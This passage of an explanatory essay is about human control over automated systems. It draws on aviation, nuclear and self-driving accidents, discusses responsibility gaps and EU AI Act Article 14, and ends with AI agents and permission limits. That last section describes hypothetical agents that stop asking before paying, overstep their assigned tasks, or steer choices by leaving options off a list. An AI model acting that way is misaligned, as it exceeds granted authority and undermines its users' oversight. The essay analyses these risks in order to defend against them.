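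People can also be wrong when they are alert. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when operators misread the situation and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and part of the reactor core melted. In other work, a person may be too slow. The National Academies suggest that in cybersecurity an AI system may sometimes have to act by itself because there is no time to ask.

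MCAS is reason enough to reject a rule that the machine always prevails. Whether it should prevail depends on how often it is right *when it and the pilot disagree*, and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the pilot is incapacitated in 95 of 100 cases where Auto-GCAS is about to pull up and the pilot has not reacted, leaving control with the pilot would mean 95 crashes, while letting the machine take over would mean five unnecessary pull-ups. But if a sensor has failed in 90 of 100 cases where a pilot keeps correcting MCAS, letting the machine prevail could mean 90 crashes.

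So neither rule holds in general. There is a good case for letting a machine override the pilot when it acts briefly, on data it can check, in a situation where a capable person would already have acted, provided the pilot knows the machine exists.

### Who may move the boundary?

A designer can change who controls what long before a person and a machine disagree. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to work at lower speeds and raised its limit on stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, two senior managers approved the change at a meeting that began at 8 am. At 11:16 the same morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed, unaware of the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew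 about it.

The machine can also move the boundary. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disengaged, and the flight computer stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Elish describes how one pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Handing over control was reasonable without reliable speed readings, but the pilots had no time to prepare, and two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. It is therefore not necessarily cautious for a machine to reduce its own role.

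Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off in advance, so they can decide at a calm moment whether it can take control. Patients whose prescriptions a program renews, and students who must pass a mastery threshold, usually have no such choice. The organisation that sets the rule could at least tell them what it is, announce any change before it takes effect, and name someone who can reverse it.

### How a machine steers a choice it doesn't make

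Formal authority gives a person less control when the machine supplies the information they act on. At Three Mile Island, the control room had no direct reading of the cooling water in an important tank. The operators relied on another instrument and wrongly concluded that there was plenty. They had the authority to shut off the pumps, and the information they had gave them a reason to do it.

The stall warning on Flight 447 was worse than missing information because it gave the pilots misleading feedback. When the nose rose far enough, the computer treated the angle reading as invalid and the warning stopped, even though raising the nose made the mistake worse. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned.

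Systems at a low level of automation can steer people too. At level 2 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer only works out the options and the person does the rest. But someone with 30 seconds to choose is unlikely to think of an option that isn't on the list, and may well take the one at the top.

A hospital could measure the pull of the top position. Say a program lists three equally suitable treatments in random order. If the order had no effect, doctors would choose the top one a third of the time. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time. If s is the share of choices in which the doctor takes whatever is at the top, and the rest depend only on the treatments themselves, then

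s + (1 − s)/3 = 0.60

and s is 0.40. The doctor signs every prescription, but the layout of the screen settles two in five. No one need have intended this, though a company that sold one of the drugs would have a reason to.

### Moral crumple zones and responsibility gaps

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the reverse, in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, protecting the technology's reputation. News reports after Three Mile Island stressed human error, although investigators also criticised the control room's design and the plant's management. In aviation, US regulations encourage blaming the pilot by making the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft and directly responsible for it, however much of the flying the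 computer does.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was wheeling her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

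The driver was partly to blame, because her job was to watch the road and she had been looking down. But an operator who is at fault can still be a moral crumple zone if she takes more of the blame than her share of control justifies. It is hard to say how much more, and Elish's evidence is a handful of well-known accidents, so it can't show how often this happens. Elish also offers a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on the software and its manufacturer. The accidents came to light only after months of inquiry, and the machine had given its operators no sign that anything was wrong.

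There is a responsibility gap when nobody seems to deserve the blame for a harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004. If a machine learns from experience, its maker can't fully predict what it will do and its operator can't fully control it, so it may be unfair to hold either responsible. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later argued that there are several such gaps. After a death, there may be no one to punish, no one who can explain the decision, and no one who has to justify it in public. There may also have been no one who felt responsible for preventing the death.

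One reply is that a company that chooses to release an unpredictable machine is responsible for taking that risk. This seems right for compensation, which the law can assign to a company whether or not anyone behaved badly, but it is less convincing for guilt. MCAS didn't learn, and its faults were ordinary engineering ones, but so many people contributed to them that blame was still hard to place. Prosecutors charged only one person, the former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

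Gaps and crumple zones are connected, because when responsibility is unclear, the nearest operator is the easiest person to blame.

### Meaningful human control

In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control to prevent gaps in responsibility. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

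Neither condition requires a person to be operating the controls. Auto-GCAS can be under meaningful human control while its pilot is unconscious, because it does what the pilot would want and its engineers understood what they were building. The original MCAS failed the tracking condition when it pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was not close to stalling. It also met the tracing condition poorly, since its pilots had never read about it and, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the project's chief engineer approved it without fully understanding it.

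| | Tracking: does it respond to the right reasons? | Tracing: does someone understand it and accept responsibility? |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor with a diagnostic program | Partly. It responds to the scan, but perhaps not to what the patient wants | Yes, if the doctor knows where it tends to err and has time to disagree |
| A driver supervising a Level 2 car | Partly. It follows the driver's steering, but may continue at full speed into glare | Doubtful, if the driver expects it to stop for every obstacle |
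| A teacher with an adaptive tutor | Only if the tutor aims at learning and not at daily use | Doubtful, if the teacher doesn't know that one lucky guess can complete a topic |

In the last two rows, someone at the company may satisfy the tracing condition even if the driver or teacher doesn't. The system could then be under meaningful human control, but not the driver's or teacher's.

The main objection is that the conditions are hard to measure. They don't settle whose reasons count when a patient wants a scan and the hospital wants to save money, and understanding comes in degrees. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, discuss a proposal to list the circumstances in which a system may operate and to bring in a person when the system is outside them. They point out that nobody can list all the circumstances of a complex environment in advance.

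A hospital could partly test whether anyone is in control of the program by telling it that a patient has refused surgery and seeing whether its advice changes, or by asking doctors to predict which cases it will get wrong. These tests couldn't prove that someone is in control, but failing them would be strong evidence that no one is.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess students or job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. *Article 14 Human oversight*,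 an online copy of the provision, also lists the ability to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. The first were due in August 2026, but a law that came into force in July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as those in education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law. (Cars mostly follow separate vehicle rules.)

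A person without time or information can't do what Article 14 describes. An official might have an eight-hour shift to approve 400 benefits decisions made by a program. She has 72 seconds for each, but checking one properly takes five minutes, so she can check only 96. If the program gets 20 of the 400 wrong and she picks files at random, she will find about five of the mistakes. About 15 people will still get the wrong decision, even though she knows about automation bias, can override any decision and has a stop button.

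The legal duties belong to the program's maker and the official's employer, so the official isn't the one breaking the law. Her employer could hire more staff, or the maker could improve the program. If the program marked 80 cases as uncertain and half of the mistakes were among them, she could check all 80 and find at least 10 mistakes.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the division of these duties, arguing that the Act's focus on makers neglects the design and working conditions that cause automation bias, and that a requirement to enable awareness of it is hard to enforce. A maker can put a warning in the manual but cannot control how many files the official receives each morning. In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green proposed a stricter approach, requiring government agencies to show that their human oversight works before adopting a system.

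Aviation suggests another test, which is whether safety depends on how quickly a person reacts. In simulator tests, Boeing found that pilots typically took about four seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation. One took more than 10 seconds and judged the result catastrophic. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has no equivalent requirement, and its stop button is useful if the harm builds slowly enough for someone to press it in time.

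### Agents that advise, act and adapt

General-purpose AI agents are language-model systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. Such agents can fit all three models at once. Someone who uses an agent to arrange conference trips may get its advice on flights, share the booking with it, and find after a few trips that it no longer asks before it pays. The agent may have inferred from her quick approvals that she trusted its choices, when she was only busy.

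Tsamados and colleagues argue that supervision is poorly suited to such systems because they accept a very wide range of instructions, can behave differently each time, and change whenever their makers update them. They prefer control by people and AI working as a team. That might keep the person better informed, but it leaves open what the agent is allowed to do while she is asleep.

An instruction to stay within the task is not enough. Suppose an agent stays within its authority in 99.9% of its actions and takes 1,000 actions a day. If the errors are independent, the chance that it oversteps at least once that day is

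1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

Approving every action at 20 seconds each would take a person more than five and a half hours, and by the afternoon she would probably be approving them without reading them.

If a developer's tests show that a new model sometimes goes beyond its assigned task, the developer has a good reason to delay the release. If the developer can't rely on the model to respect its limits, a customer who types "don't spend more than $500" shouldn't rely on it either. Even a model that passes may overstep in a situation the tests didn't cover.

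A permission limit works differently because it holds whatever the model does. A payment card with a $500 limit blocks a $600 purchase even if the agent has concluded that the owner would want it. Similarly, the user's software can let an agent read a folder but not delete anything, or draft emails but not send them. It can require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo. The agent must not be able to change these limits, even if it has learned that its user always approves its requests. An adaptive system can reasonably learn how much to explain or which flights to suggest, but it should have to ask before gaining more authority.

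Limiting an agent's permissions does not always prevent bad results. The agent may combine several permitted actions into a result that nobody would have approved, and people who get tired of being asked may grant it every permission. Limits also do little to stop an agent from steering people's choices, since one that cannot book anything can still leave the cheapest flight off its list. They do help with assigning responsibility, provided the system records who granted each permission and when. If the agent books the wrong flight, the record shows whether it exceeded its permissions, which suggests the company that built it is responsible, or stayed within them, which makes the person who granted them at least partly responsible.
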